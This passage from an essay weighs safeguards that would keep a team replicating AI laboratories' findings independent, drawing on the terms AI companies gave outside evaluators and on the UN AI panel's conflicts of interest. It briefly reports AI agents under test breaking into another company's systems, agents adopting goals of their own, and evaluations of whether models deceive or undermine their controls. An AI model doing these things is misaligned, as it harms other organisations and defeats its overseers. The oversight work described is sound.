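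The evidence on hiring is mixed. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that rating analysts who went to work for a company they had rated became more generous to it before they moved. But Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, so the hope of a better job can also encourage good work. A one-year wait before checkers can join a laboratory they have checked is a reasonable compromise, because a long ban would drive away capable people.

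### The terms AI companies gave outside evaluators

AI companies' agreements with outside safety evaluators are a guide to what they might offer a replication team, although the evaluators assess whether models are dangerous and whether safeguards work rather than checking scientific findings.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators employee-like access to its work, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describe what each company then did.

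| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Employee-like | A separate agreed scope for each group |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

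Anthropic's promise on publication received the most attention, and Boero (2026) put it in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The promise applies to METR, while Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the government examiners who work inside banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't remove its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such close ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

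Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic supplies the METR team's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This is a form of dependence, though there may be good security reasons for it.

METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a main estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

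The public statement accurately summarized the main estimate, but only someone with access to the private figures could have told readers how close that estimate was to two. Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without most of the evidence.

METR deals with company influence on its reports in two ways that take little work. In May 2026, METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of a review of an earlier Anthropic report, with an appendix on the differences. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but it would be easier to hold METR accountable for a false statement than for saying nothing.

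OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

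NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short, but praised the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to run it.

A dispute over access began within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

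Outsiders can't yet judge who is correct about the scope, but they know about the disagreement, and Apollo had secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public. A replication team should insist on the same right. It stops a company from presenting a narrow check as a broad one, though it doesn't restore lost access.

### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

A body with no contract with an AI company can still face questions about its donors. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and the panel's 40 experts write reports for governments on AI's risks and benefits. On 21 September 2026 the panel published a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

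Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper Byline Times, under the headline *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN had set out its general safeguards before the dispute. According to its *FAQ*, members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

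Disclosing interests to the UN does not help outsiders if the UN keeps the declarations private. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, noted that the panel's first report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but did not give amounts, conditions or members' individual interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

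Part of the problem dates from the panel's creation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, governments could not agree on detailed principles and left open how the panel would set its rules. At the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, an assembly of member states sets the rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest.

The brief is some evidence that donors weren't protecting OpenAI. The UN press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) attributes the incident first to neglected basic cybersecurity, and warns that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own. But harsh findings don't prove independence, because a donor may favour a rival company or want stricter rules. Readers need to see the donation amounts, conditions and declarations to judge for themselves.

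European rules are stricter, at least as written. EU (2025) rules say that experts on the scientific panel for the AI Act should be independent of any AI provider. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), argues that AI companies have funded so much academic work that the European Commission will be unable to manage the resulting conflicts of interest. If that is right, excluding everyone with any link to industry could leave a replication team without enough experts. The team could instead exclude people with a current financial interest in the company and publish its members' older ties.

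### What the safeguards cost

A team like the one in the model budget, which checks 40 findings a year for $1.3 million, might be able to guard against each way a laboratory could capture it.

| Route | Safeguard | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses the team | Random draw from people who have passed a planted-error test | Sometimes a less suitable expert |
| It pays the team | A fixed fee from a common fund, whatever the verdict | A levy or donations, and someone to run the fund |
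| It controls access | A list of required material, and a public record of refusals | Data security, and some checks without a verdict |
| It edits or delays the report | A 30-day limit, and an outside referee for redactions | Legal fees, and a small risk of releasing something harmful |
| It hires the staff | A one-year wait before joining a company they checked | Up to $150,000 per departure |
| It supplies the AI tools | Models from several companies, including some the team runs itself | Perhaps another $20,000 a year, and some weaker tools |

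A team that makes its staff wait a year after leaving before they take a job at a laboratory may have to pay them for that year. One person's pay of $150,000 is about 12% of the team's annual budget. If the team doesn't pay them, it will probably have to offer higher salaries to attract staff.

A team that holds a company's unpublished data also becomes a target for thieves. METR (2026) reports that in March of that year, attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left open by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. A small team could avoid some of this expense by inspecting the data on the company's premises, but it would then depend on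 the company for access again.

Access is also the hardest term to enforce. OpenAI has described its earlier outside testing as open-ended, with teams applying their own methods, but this freedom helps little if the company decides what material they can test. A replication team can't force a company to hand over its logs, but it can publish a list of what it requested and received, and refuse to call a finding confirmed if something essential is missing. Journals or hospitals could make this more effective by ignoring findings without a completed check.

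The team also needs checking. Having a second team repeat a random seven of its 35 data analyses and proofs, as in Gujarat's 20% back-checks, would cost about $182,000 a year, or 14% of the budget. If the first team had softened seven of the 35 reports, there would be an 82% chance that the sample included at least one of them, though the second team would still have to recognise it. A cheaper option would be to publish the team's working notes and have an outsider compare them with the final report, which could reveal softened wording but not a lenient analysis.

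The random draw and the fixed fee should come first, because they remove the incentive to please a particular company. Publication rights should come next, because they cost little and a team can rarely negotiate them after it has found something embarrassing.

### Governments, rivals and the team's own budget

Public grants would protect a team from AI companies but expose it to pressure from governments. A government may want its country's leading AI company to look good, or want a finding that supports its health policy to be confirmed. Even a respected scientific body can face this pressure. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues regard as a greater threat to the IPCC's independence than its funding.

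One recommendation is that donors to the UN panel pay into a common pool, so that no country's money supports a particular report. A replication team could also ask for a five-year grant that gives the funder no right to approve the team's reports. Such a grant would give the public less control over how the team spent its money and make a bad team harder to close.

A government might also use one failed replication as a reason to act against a company it disliked. The US government has this kind of power. In June 2026, according to Tucker and colleagues, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days, and officials then reversed the decision at their own discretion. The team can't prevent such misuse, but it can state clearly how uncertain a failure is and that one failed finding is not a judgment on the whole company.

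Rival laboratories have an interest in seeing the findings of the company under review fail. They might press for more checks of a competitor's findings, though choosing findings by lottery makes this harder. They might also offer free tools for the checks or lend a scientist who would learn the competitor's methods. Nobody who works for a competitor should see unpublished data, even though this rules out some of the best specialists. The team should also limit how much money comes from any one company. If ten companies each paid 10% of the budget, one could leave in anger without forcing the team to close.

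The team may also come to depend on finding failures to keep its funding. A funder who sees ten failed findings one year and two the next could decide that the team has become lazy or is no longer needed, when the laboratories may have become more careful. Staff who expect this will be tempted to treat borderline results as failures.

To counter this, a funder should look at the team's false alarms in its planted-error tests and have a second team repeat some of the checks that ended in failure. The team should also publish its confirmations as prominently as its failures. A hospital about to hire physiotherapists because of the walking study needs to know if the study is right.
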